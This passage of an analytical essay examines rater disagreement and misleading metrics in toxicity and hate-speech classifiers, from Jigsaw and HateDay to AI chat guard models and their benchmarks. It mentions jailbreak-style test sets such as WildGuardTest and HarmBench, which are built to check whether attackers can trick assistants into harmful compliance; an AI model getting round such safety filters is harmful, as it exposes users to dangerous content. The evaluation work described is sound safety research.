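| Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opinions, with slips estimated from repeat ratings | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Opinions, with slips estimated by a recommender | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Every vote, slips included | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The recommender in the third row is for datasets without repeat ratings. It predicts each rater's votes from those of similar raters and counts the votes it gets wrong as slips by the rater. The oracle's AUC differs by 0.07 between the two methods, more than the gap between the best and worst entries in the contest table above.

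The researchers also trained a neural network with a popular design from the 2019 contest. Its AUC was 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against opinions. The better-known fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers, the best published model on majority labels (0.95) and the oracle on opinions (0.73).

As a check, the researchers found 2,662 cases in which one rater had judged the same comment at least three times, and took that rater's most common answer as the truth. They then gave the method only one answer from each case. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the AUC calculated from the truth.

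### How firm is the limit of 0.73?

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of AUC. The oracle's accuracy can't be beaten because no single answer can match more raters than the majority's. But AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, and the oracle only answers yes or no.

Suppose a test has 1,000 comments. Nobody finds 800 of them toxic, 30% of people find another 150 toxic, and 80% of people find the last 50 toxic. If one random person labels each comment, about 85 will be labeled toxic, 45 from the middle group and 40 from the last. The oracle flags only the last group, so it catches 40 of the 85 comments labeled toxic and flags 10 of the 915 labeled harmless. The AUC of a yes-or-no classifier is the average of its recall and the share of harmless items it doesn't flag, so the oracle's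 AUC is 0.73. A classifier that also flagged the middle group would get 0.94, and one that ranked the comments by how many people find them toxic would get 0.96.

With the same raters, the oracle can therefore be limited to 0.73 while a ranking classifier can still reach 0.96. Comparing the oracle's 0.73 with a contest score of 0.95 exaggerates how much disagreement lowers AUC.

Gordon and colleagues would reply that a platform can't act on a ranking. It has to remove the comment or leave it up, and some people will disagree with either choice. In the invented example, removing the middle group would displease 70% of people and leaving it up would displease 30%, and a better classifier can't change either figure. The oracle's recall shows this better than its AUC does. In the Jigsaw data, half of the judgments that a comment is toxic are about comments the majority found acceptable.

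The researchers used the same method to measure the oracle's accuracy on other datasets. It was 99.7% for choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for the CIFAR-10H photographs, where much of the disagreement arises because the pictures are tiny. It fell to 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages and 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles. The researchers conclude that disagreement barely affects traditional tasks but severely limits social ones.

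The contrast is real but smaller than it looks from comparing 91.1% with 0.73, because the first is an accuracy and the second an AUC. The oracle's AUC, precision and recall on the Jigsaw data imply an accuracy of roughly 90%, about the same as for the photographs. That accuracy is much less impressive for the comments, because most people find most of them harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would also agree with people most of the time.

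A later Jigsaw contest asked entrants which of two comments was more toxic and scored them on the share of pairs they ordered as a rater had. In *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments 14th Place Solution* (2022), a combination of six models reached 0.7196 on the validation pairs. That is far below 0.9885, although both numbers are shares of correctly ordered pairs. Most of the 2018 pairs set an abusive comment against an ordinary one, while the later pairs were harder because people often disagree about which of two comments is worse. The entrant never scored above 0.656 when training on a separate hate-speech dataset, apparently because that dataset's labels reflected different judgements.

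### A written policy instead of a poll

A platform might object that its classifier is meant to apply a written policy, not its users' opinions of what is toxic. On this view, a rater who personally finds a forbidden slur harmless is wrong about the policy, and the right label doesn't depend on how many people share the rater's opinion.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two purposes. Descriptive labelling asks raters for their own opinions and treats disagreement as information. Prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one set of rules, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the rules are unclear. Content moderation is their main example of prescriptive labelling. They warn that most datasets follow neither approach, so they don't record the range of opinion or apply a consistent rule.

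They tested the difference by asking three groups of 20 people, each given different instructions, to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
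| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same tweets. The raters seem to have followed their own views despite the definition. The Jigsaw data also rest on a one-sentence definition of "toxic" that mentions the reader's likely reaction. Their labels are therefore closer to a poll of raters' opinions than to the enforcement of a policy, and detailed rules might remove some of the disagreement that Gordon and colleagues measured.

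Detailed rules would also raise the ceiling. If two raters agree 93.7% of the time and make independent mistakes, each applies the guidelines correctly about 97% of the time, and the majority of three raters would be right about 99.7% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on hard cases, so the majority would be right less often than that, but a better classifier would still have more room to show an improvement than it does when raters give their opinions.

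This only partly answers the objection that raters disagree. The experiment covered 200 tweets and one set of guidelines. High agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules may still be bad. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case and that raters' biases can survive clear instructions. Professional judgement doesn't remove disagreement either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Users who dislike a decision will also dislike it just as much if the classifier followed the policy perfectly.

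A perfect score therefore means that the classifier enforces the policy as well as trained reviewers do if the labels were made under a detailed policy, but if the labels record majority opinion, it means that the classifier always gives the same answer as the larger group of raters.

Jigsaw has moved towards written rules. Its 2025 contest asked entrants to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a specific rule of the community where it was posted, according to Mastercard's *external events* page. The site clist.by lists a score of 0.93 for the entry in 12th place.

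### Choosing whose opinion counts

Some platforms may not want to write a rule for every case, or may serve communities that disagree about which comments are toxic. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that a classifier's operator should choose the people it imitates. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment. The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, or half Black members when a comment concerns race. The system picks many random juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages.

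The researchers trained the jury learning model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people out of a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting an individual's rating, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. A version that used only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals.

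The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. With jury learning, the figures were 0.62 and 0.65.

Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries the researchers could analyse, the share of non-white jurors averaged 2.9 times the share among the original raters. Replacing the ordinary classifier with these juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The choice of whose judgments to use can therefore matter far more than the last few thousandths of AUC, and its effect can't be measured on a leaderboard that scores every model against one set of correct labels.

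Jury learning leaves the disagreement among raters in place but requires the operator to state openly whose views prevail. Under a majority vote, that depends on who happened to label the data. Jury learning also requires information about raters' race, gender and politics, and some combinations of these have few raters. The test data included ratings from only 54 conservative Hispanic men. The study did not test whether users of a real platform would accept the juries' decisions more readily.

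### How many raters a comment needs

Both of Gordon's methods need several votes per comment, and votes cost money. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many are enough, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes per pair and compared them with a model trained on majority labels.

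The number of raters needed depended on what the model was for. Ten raters gave 91% of the possible improvement in predicting how the votes would split overall, but only 74% of the improvement in telling disputed items from clear ones, which took 20 to 50 raters to level off. An exploratory repeat on 990 AI chat conversations, each rated as safe or unsafe by at least 58 people, showed the same pattern. Three raters gave 90% of the improvement in predicting the split and 62% of the improvement in identifying disputed items.

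By that standard, the four to ten raters per comment in Jigsaw's 2019 data are enough to estimate the general spread of opinion but too few to identify disputed comments reliably. Kohli's training set had only 2,179 items, however, and a model trained on 1.8 million comments may make up for having fewer votes on each. Researchers still don't know how best to split a fixed budget between more items and more raters.

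Kohli also tried an easier substitute, which treats every training label as slightly uncertain. This brought the model's predictions closer to the real vote splits but did not help it find the disputed items, because its predictions became equally uncertain for every item. Other researchers are looking for better ways to use the votes themselves. Kohli cites a 2025 study in which Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets.

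On majority labels, the model trained on all 100 votes scored 77.8% and the model trained on majority labels scored 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first model was much better at recognising which items people disagree about. A platform that sends disputed posts to human reviewers and handles clear ones automatically would have good reason to prefer the first model, though the accuracy scores don't show this advantage.

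## HateDay: hate-speech detectors on a random day of Twitter

About one comment in ten in the Jigsaw contest was labeled "toxic". Hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or gender, is far rarer on social networks. Researchers therefore seek it out when they build test sets, often by searching for likely words, so the sets are quite unlike an ordinary day's posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference matters for hate-speech detectors.

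HateDay contains 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

The researchers then compared three kinds of test. The first, functional tests, are short invented sentences that each check one skill. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original English set, which covers 29 skills, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten other languages. Some of the sentences express hate through slurs or swearing. Others look similar but are harmless, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The second kind, academic datasets, contain real posts that researchers collected and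 labelled, and the third was the random day of Twitter.

Average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on tweets from the random day. One English model scored 98.7% on HateCheck and 4.2% on the random-day tweets.

### What rarity does to precision

Much of that fall would happen even if a detector worked equally well everywhere. For example, a detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate might screen 100,000 posts.

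| | Balanced test | Random day |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 50,000 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 40,000 | 560 |
| Harmless posts | 50,000 | 99,300 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,000 | 1,986 |
| Precision | 97.6% | 22.0% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. But the random day has 142 harmless posts for each hateful one, so nearly four in five of the detector's flags are wrong.

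The same arithmetic affects which improvements are worth making. Suppose developers can either raise recall to 90% or halve the false-positive rate to 1%.

| | Accuracy, balanced test | Precision, balanced test | Precision, random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 89.0% | 97.6% | 22.0% |
| Recall raised to 90% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 24.1% |
| False-positive rate cut to 1% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 36.1% |

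Raising recall adds five points of accuracy on the balanced test and catches another 70 hateful posts on the random day, but barely changes precision. Cutting the false-positive rate adds only half a point of accuracy on that test, which few leaderboard readers would notice, but keeps 993 harmless posts from being wrongly flagged on the random day.

### How much skill the detectors really lost

Average precision also falls as prevalence falls, even if a detector ranks posts just as well. A program that ranks posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.7% on the random day and above 60% on HateCheck. At least 2,275 of HateCheck's 3,728 cases are hateful, by the breakdown in Wang and Song (2026), *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. Against these baselines, a score of 87.2% on a functional test is less impressive than it looks, and 9.4% on the random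 day is less poor.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how far prevalence alone can lower the score. It assumes that a detector's scores for harmless posts follow a bell curve, and that its scores for hateful posts follow the same curve shifted upwards. The size of the shift determines the AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence.

| AUC | Average precision, 65% hateful | Average precision, 0.7% hateful |
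|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 60% |

A detector with the ranking ability in the first row, which matches the average score on the functional tests, would get only about 4% on the random day. The real average was 9.4%. So the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% is not evidence that detectors in general rank tweets worse than they rank test sentences. If anything, they rank tweets better, which makes sense because HateCheck's harmless sentences were written to resemble hate and most tweets don't resemble it. The calculation supports only this broad conclusion, because real scores don't follow bell curves and the averages mix many models and languages.

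If the English model that scored 98.7% on HateCheck had done as well on the random day's tweets, its AUC would have been nearly 0.98 and its average precision above 50%, or about 40% if only one tweet in 500 were hateful. Its actual average precision was 4.2%. The rarity of hateful tweets can't explain a gap that large, so most of the model's skill with HateCheck's sentences did not carry over to tweets.

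### Languages, and the tweets that fooled the detectors

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, returned to that day with a bigger sample in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Annotators labeled 540,000 tweets, including 30,000 random ones for each language, using a stricter definition based on Twitter's own policy at the time. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful by that standard. Among detectors that give a score for ranking tweets, the best in every language was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw that rates how toxic a text is. Of its ratings, the one for attacks on identity comes closest to measuring hate speech.

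| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision | Multiple of a random ranking | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | about 50 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | about 90 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | about 200 | 0.38 |
| German | 74 | 12% | about 50 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 11% | about 55 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | about 30 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | about 65 | 0.43 |
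| Turkish | 151 | 2% | about 4 | 0.65 |

Neither prevalence nor disagreement between annotators explains the differences between languages, which leaves the detectors' ability. Turkish has more hateful tweets than any language but French, which should help its detector, yet the detector barely beats a random ranking. The Turkish annotators also agreed with one another the most, and the Spanish ones the least. The figures for Portuguese and Indonesian rest on fewer than 40 hateful tweets each and could easily shift, but the Turkish result rests on 151.

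The researchers read the highest-scoring non-hateful tweets. Offensive tweets, which swear at or insult someone without attacking a protected group, made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score. Detectors also gave high scores to tweets that quoted or discussed hate, and they made mistakes on unusual spellings. Some tweets depended on context that they didn't include. The 2024 study also found a cause in the training data, since academic datasets focus on different target groups from the ones that people on Twitter attacked most.

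Offensive tweets hurt detectors' performance so much partly because they are so common. A detector that can't tell an insult from an attack on a group may do well on a test set with equal numbers of each, but insults far outnumber hate speech on Twitter, so many of the tweets it flags there will be only insults.

Perspective's scores can also mislead when hateful posts are rare. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of a violation on such a dataset, it would mean a chance of under 3% on a platform where 0.7% of posts violate. Anyone who reads it as "80% likely to be hateful" will remove many harmless posts. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, which will take away the strongest of the tested detectors in most languages.

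### Newer models

The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in late 2025. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. Much like the older detectors, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision.

The prompt may be partly to blame, because it told GPT-5.1 that hate speech often includes subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, whereas the annotators counted only direct attacks and the promotion of violence. A model that followed the prompt would flag tweets that the annotators had not labelled as hate speech. GPT-5.1 also answered only yes or no, so the test doesn't show whether it would rank tweets for reviewers better than Perspective did. Models have improved since, and a fairer test would give them the annotators' guidelines and ask for a graded score.

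The weakness would not have shown up in accuracy, which is usually a poor guide when violations are rare. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled 133 posts from the social network Bluesky with an accuracy of 97.7%. It found one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged one other, so it was no more accurate than a program that flags nothing. Three hateful posts are too few to measure recall.

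Newer models have little room left to improve on HateCheck. Wang and Song tested four language models in September 2026 and found balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items left alone) of 95.3% to 96.6%. The margins of error mostly overlap, so the test hardly distinguishes the models any more. All four were wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent. These shared errors were concentrated on abuse of individuals, which the models tended to call hate but HateCheck's definition excludes. Much of the remaining gap to 100% therefore comes from a disagreement about the definition, which a better model won't remove.

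The four models' totals were similar, but some missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups. HateCheck repeats 421 sentence templates for seven groups, changing only the group. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. When Hy4 missed one, it usually explained the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. On a platform, where attacks on women are common, a gap like that could matter more than the 1.3 points between the best and worst totals.

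### What people would have to read

The detectors are too unreliable to remove tweets on their own, so they are more useful for choosing which ones people should read. Tonneau and colleagues estimated in 2024 that reviewers would have to read about 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.7%, they would read about 17 other tweets for each hateful one they caught. A detector with the same recall and half the false-positive rate would cut the reading to a little over 5% of tweets.

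The 2026 results are similar. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, where one tweet in 22 was hateful. The same threshold on a balanced test would have 94% precision.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a cheaper strategy, in which reviewers start with tweets that score high and are already attracting reactions. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% collected 80% of the reactions. Preventing 80% of the reactions would cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue across the eight languages, or about $400 million a year, compared with 16.6% for catching 80% of the hateful tweets. The number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023 would have been enough to prevent 24.5% of the reactions on average.

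These costs assume three reviewers for every tweet, and with one reviewer they fall to about a third. The simulation also makes the generous assumptions that early attention predicts later attention and that reviewers act quickly, because it uses reactions from the first ten minutes both to choose the tweets and to measure the exposure that review prevents.

Twitter did much less than this. Five months after the sampled day, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, only slightly above the rate for other tweets. HateDay concludes that hate persists because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. But the two are hard to separate, because poor detection makes review more expensive. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because it has more tweets and partly because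 the detector ranked them worse.

### Hand's "illusion of progress"

The statistician David Hand warned of this kind of gap in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), arguing that small gains on a test sample are often worth little in use because the differences between the test and the real problem are larger than the gains.

Hand started from the observation that simple methods achieve most of the possible improvement in accuracy. On ten datasets, he compared the best published error rate with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a straight boundary. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85%, and usually over 90%, of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Later methods improve on it by using finer details of the data, which Hand expected to be the first to change.

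His example used a British bank's loan records. He built a linear classifier and a more elaborate decision tree on early customers and used both to predict which later customers would fail to repay. The tree was better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known until about then whether its first 5,000 customers had repaid. By the time it could have used the tree, the advantage was almost gone.

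Hand added that the definition of a class may be arbitrary. Banks often count a customer as defaulting after three months of missed payments, but four would be as sensible. The labels may also be wrong, which pulls a classifier's estimated odds towards even. If 3% of labels are wrong in each class, a post that is certain to violate appears to have a 97% chance of violating, and a platform that removes only posts above 98% would remove nothing. Hand also pointed out that most comparisons treat false positives and false negatives as equally serious, which is rarely true.

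In *Comment*, one of the replies the journal printed, Friedman (2006) accepted most of Hand's premises but objected to the word "illusion". In more than half of Hand's ten datasets, the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one, and in one it made nearly six times as many. Hand had already argued that such ratios concern only a small proportion of new cases. Friedman called that true but irrelevant, because a postcode reader that makes twice as many errors costs the post office twice as much in misdirected mail.

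He also doubted that simple methods handle change any better. Modern methods have a setting that a cautious user can adjust to fit the training data less closely. He thought that good, representative training data usually matters more than the choice of classifier.

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, offered more evidence for simple rules but described an important exception to Hand's argument, a way to compare classifiers when nobody knows the class ratio or the costs. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the field had made substantial advances and questioned only how large they were in practice. He accepted the postcode example, reasoning that handwriting on envelopes probably changes little.

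### Hand's argument and the random day

Hand's warning about definitions applies well to hate speech, which is much more like the bank's problem than the post office's. Two careful studies of the same day, by largely the same people, put the average share of hateful tweets at 0.7% and 0.29%. The averages cover somewhat different samples, but most of the difference comes from the stricter definition. A detector tuned to the looser definition would start with many false positives under the stricter one, however far it led its rivals. The model that fell from 98.7% to 4.2% is as good an example of a fragile test-set advantage as any in Hand's paper.

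His argument is weaker on prevalence, because a change in how rare hate is does not by itself reorder detectors. If one detector catches more hate than another at every false-positive rate, it also has higher precision at every prevalence, so a developer can compare the two without knowing how rare hate will be. This is the kind of case Holte had in mind. The reasoning fails when the posts themselves change, for example when the harmless posts include far more insults than those in the test set did.

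The evidence doesn't favour simpler models either. Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on 38 million records, did better on real tweets than the academic detectors, though it still performed badly. None of these studies tested a plain linear classifier, so they can't rule out that one would have done as well. But their results fit Friedman's view that the training data matters most.

Friedman's point about the post office also applies here. Each false flag wastes a reviewer's time or removes someone's harmless post, so halving the number of false flags halves that harm, even when the gain in accuracy looks tiny. The half-point of accuracy in the worked example is valuable if it holds on the platform as well as on the test set. Checking this requires measuring it on a random sample of the platform's posts.

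A random sample measures changes in the false-positive rate far more precisely than changes in recall. Only 58 of the 30,000 random English tweets were hateful, so a recall of 80% measured on them has a standard error of about 5 points. A false-positive rate of 2%, measured on the other 29,942, has a standard error of under 0.1 points. With a sample of that size, a platform could confirm a cut in the false-positive rate from 2% to 1%, but it could easily miss a rise in recall from 80% to 90%. To detect that rise reliably, it would have to label many more tweets, or oversample tweets the classifier scores highly and correct for the oversampling.

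## Safety filters for AI chat: public benchmarks near saturation

Companies that run AI assistants check users' requests and the assistant's replies with guard models, which are classifiers similar to the ones the Twitter studies used on posts. A guard model can block a request before the assistant answers, hold back a harmful answer, or flag logged conversations for human review. If it misses a harmful request, someone may get instructions for a weapon, while a false flag may turn away a student who asked how nerve agents work.

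OpenAI described its moderation classifier in 2022 and released test data with it. At the end of 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a language model trained to read a conversation alongside a list of forbidden categories and write "safe" or "unsafe". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a newer guard model, credits Llama Guard with setting the pattern for later open guard models, including WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma in 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025. Also in 2025, Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from written rules. Other developers made guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard could apply any policy its operator supplied.

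Some of the newest guard models are small and need little compute. HaloGuard, which Astroware released in July 2026, has a version with only 0.8 billion parameters. Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, generates no text and returns 14 scores, one for each kind of harm.

Developers compare safety filters on much the same public test sets. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 real messages from chatbot users, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). WildGuardTest mixes ordinary requests with ones that try to trick the assistant. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the OpenAI Moderation set, which covers hate, violence, harassment and sexual content, and Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, which uses 12 main categories of harm and 9 narrower ones. HarmBench contains only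 harmful requests, because its purpose was to test whether attackers could get an assistant to comply with them.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of four of these sets. The last column is calculated from the share of harmful requests and gives F1 as a percentage, the usual format among guard developers.

| Test set | Requests | Harmful | F1 of a filter that flags everything |
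|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 47% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 61% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 54% | 70% |
| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 100% |

### A filter that flags everything

A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 2*m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the share of harmful items. Lipton and colleagues described this property of F1 in 2014. On R-Judge, a set of AI agent records, a filter that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 69.0%.

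Wang and colleagues also tested two models that have nearly the same F1 on R-Judge. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flags only 3% of the harmless records but misses nearly half of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 70.2%. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flags 96% of the harmless records and misses almost no unsafe ones, which works out to an F1 of about 70%. Their balanced accuracy is 76% and 52%, respectively, compared with 50% for labeling every record "unsafe".

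A filter that flags every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench's requests, because all of them are harmful. In HaloGuard's published comparison, eight of ten guard models scored above 97% on them, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 100%. These scores count towards each model's average over seven test sets, although they don't measure false flags.

Even when a benchmark has similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, F1 can rank a model that flags almost everything above a more accurate one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guard models on about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, another small model, flagged 10% and missed 54%. These rates give Llama an F1 of about 67%, the same as flagging everything, and OLMo only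 about 59%, although OLMo's accuracy is 68% and Llama's is 54%. Hu avoids this problem by reporting macro-F1, which averages the F1 for harmful items with the F1 for harmless ones and comes to 64% for OLMo and 44% for Llama.

PHTest measures false flags with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 72% of them. The same model had an F1 of 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of assistant answers, compared with 28% for ShieldGemma's largest version. ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of the PHTest prompts, so choosing by F1 alone would favor the model with far more false flags.

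### Who decides that a label is wrong

HaloGuard's smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9% over the seven test sets, against 87.0% for the best rival. By the test labels, it missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of safe ones. Its developers then reviewed 1,420 failures from two rounds of testing. They attributed 648 (45.6%) to model errors and 731 (51.5%) to incorrect test labels, and left 41 undecided because their own rules were ambiguous.

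Nearly all the mislabels were safe requests that the test had marked as harmful. The makers judged that such requests made up 77% of the model's apparent misses, while only 3% of its over-flags were harmful requests marked as safe. These shares imply about 930 misses and 490 over-flags among the failures. With the labels corrected, the model's F1 rises to 95.3% and its miss rate falls to 3.1%.

The fall in the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2% after correction is harder to accept. The makers attribute it mainly to the relabelled requests being counted as safe. But 490 wrongly flagged requests at a rate of 4.3% imply more than 11,000 safe requests, and adding about 700 more would lower the rate only to about 4%. The report also gives two different sets of uncorrected error rates for the larger version of HaloGuard.

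The developers reviewed only their own model's failures. Their headline comparison is fair because it uses uncorrected scores for every model, but the rivals have no corrected scores to compare with the 95.3%.

Scoring the rivals on the corrected labels would still favour the model under review, because its own apparent failures determine which labels are checked. Suppose two equally good filters, A and B, take a test of 1,000 requests, 60 of which are wrongly labelled. Each filter makes 40 mistakes on the 940 correctly labelled requests. On the other 60, each gives the right answer 40 times and matches the wrong label 20 times. A's makers review A's 80 apparent failures and correct the 40 labels that turn out to be wrong. B was right on 30 of those 40.

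| Labels used | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Corrected only where A failed | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| All 60 corrected | 94.0% | 94.0% |

A gains a point for every correction, while B gains 30 points and loses the 10 it had earned by repeating the wrong label. A also keeps the 20 points it earned by repeating wrong labels, because nobody reviews an answer that matches the label. Reviews of ImageNet had the same problem. The HaloGuard paper calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound, because some failures were not reviewed and undecided ones counted against the model. That reasoning leaves out the wrong labels the model agreed with, and correcting those would lower its score.

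*HaloGuard 1.0* lists some of the supposed mislabels, including "Tell me a joke about men", "Write a plan for world domination" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Most people would probably call these harmless. But the makers judged them by HaloGuard's rules, and the first would be correctly labeled harmful in a dataset whose rules forbid jokes about a whole sex. So some of the 731 are disagreements about what counts as harmful, not label errors.

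Another audit, which used different rules, concluded that the public labels are too lenient rather than too strict. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined items that its own model flagged but the test had marked as safe, using two published policies, one from OpenAI and one from the industry group MLCommons. A label changed only if all three reviewers agreed. The paper puts the share of changed labels at 14.67% for BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, and 14.44% for ToxicChat, which is also one of HaloGuard's seven test sets. Both audits looked mainly at cases where corrections would benefit their own models.

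It is safer to review every item, or to choose items without looking at any competing model's answers. *ATBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in the records of AI agents. Five reviewers checked the whole dataset before release. They changed only a few of the safe and unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the finer categories of unsafe records. The reviewers were not independent, since they came from the team that built the test, but they checked every item regardless of whether any guard model had failed on it.

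Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this on a much larger scale. They relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0, OpenAI Moderation and the collection that contains WildGuardTest, using one list of 15 harms. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled each item separately. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 items, and their answer became the label. People labelled the other 12,327.

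Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but people labelled only 38% of it. If the three models make the same mistake on an item, no one will have checked it, and on HateCheck different models were often wrong about the same sentences. The researchers also don't report how many of the original labels changed, so GuardZoo gives no error rate for the older sets.

A guard's score can depend heavily on learning a particular set of labels. The largest Qwen3Guard model matched 76.1% of GuardZoo's safe-or-unsafe verdicts before training on the new labels and 89.0% afterwards. Part of that gain disappears on unfamiliar material. After training, the model had an F1 of 91.3% on new items from the datasets it had trained on, but only 36.9% on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which Mo and colleagues had kept out of its training. All the labels follow one policy, so a change of rules can't explain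 the drop. The requests were different, and harmful ones were probably rarer, which also lowers F1.

### Whose policy the test follows

Guard models are meant to catch different things, so a guard can follow its own policy perfectly and still lose points on every public benchmark. GuardZoo's 15 harms include copyright violations, misinformation and controversial politics, none of which has its own category among the 14 in Iris Content Guard's policy. HaloGuard is meant to detect harmful requests, so it passes a message in which the user merely swears at the assistant, which a test of toxic language would count as a violation.

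There is some evidence that the public labels follow their datasets' rules fairly closely. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, under each dataset's own rules and without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87, which on a balanced sample means that each differed from the labels on about six items in a hundred. The sample is small and language models did the checking, but the result suggests that many of the errors guard developers report come from applying a different policy.

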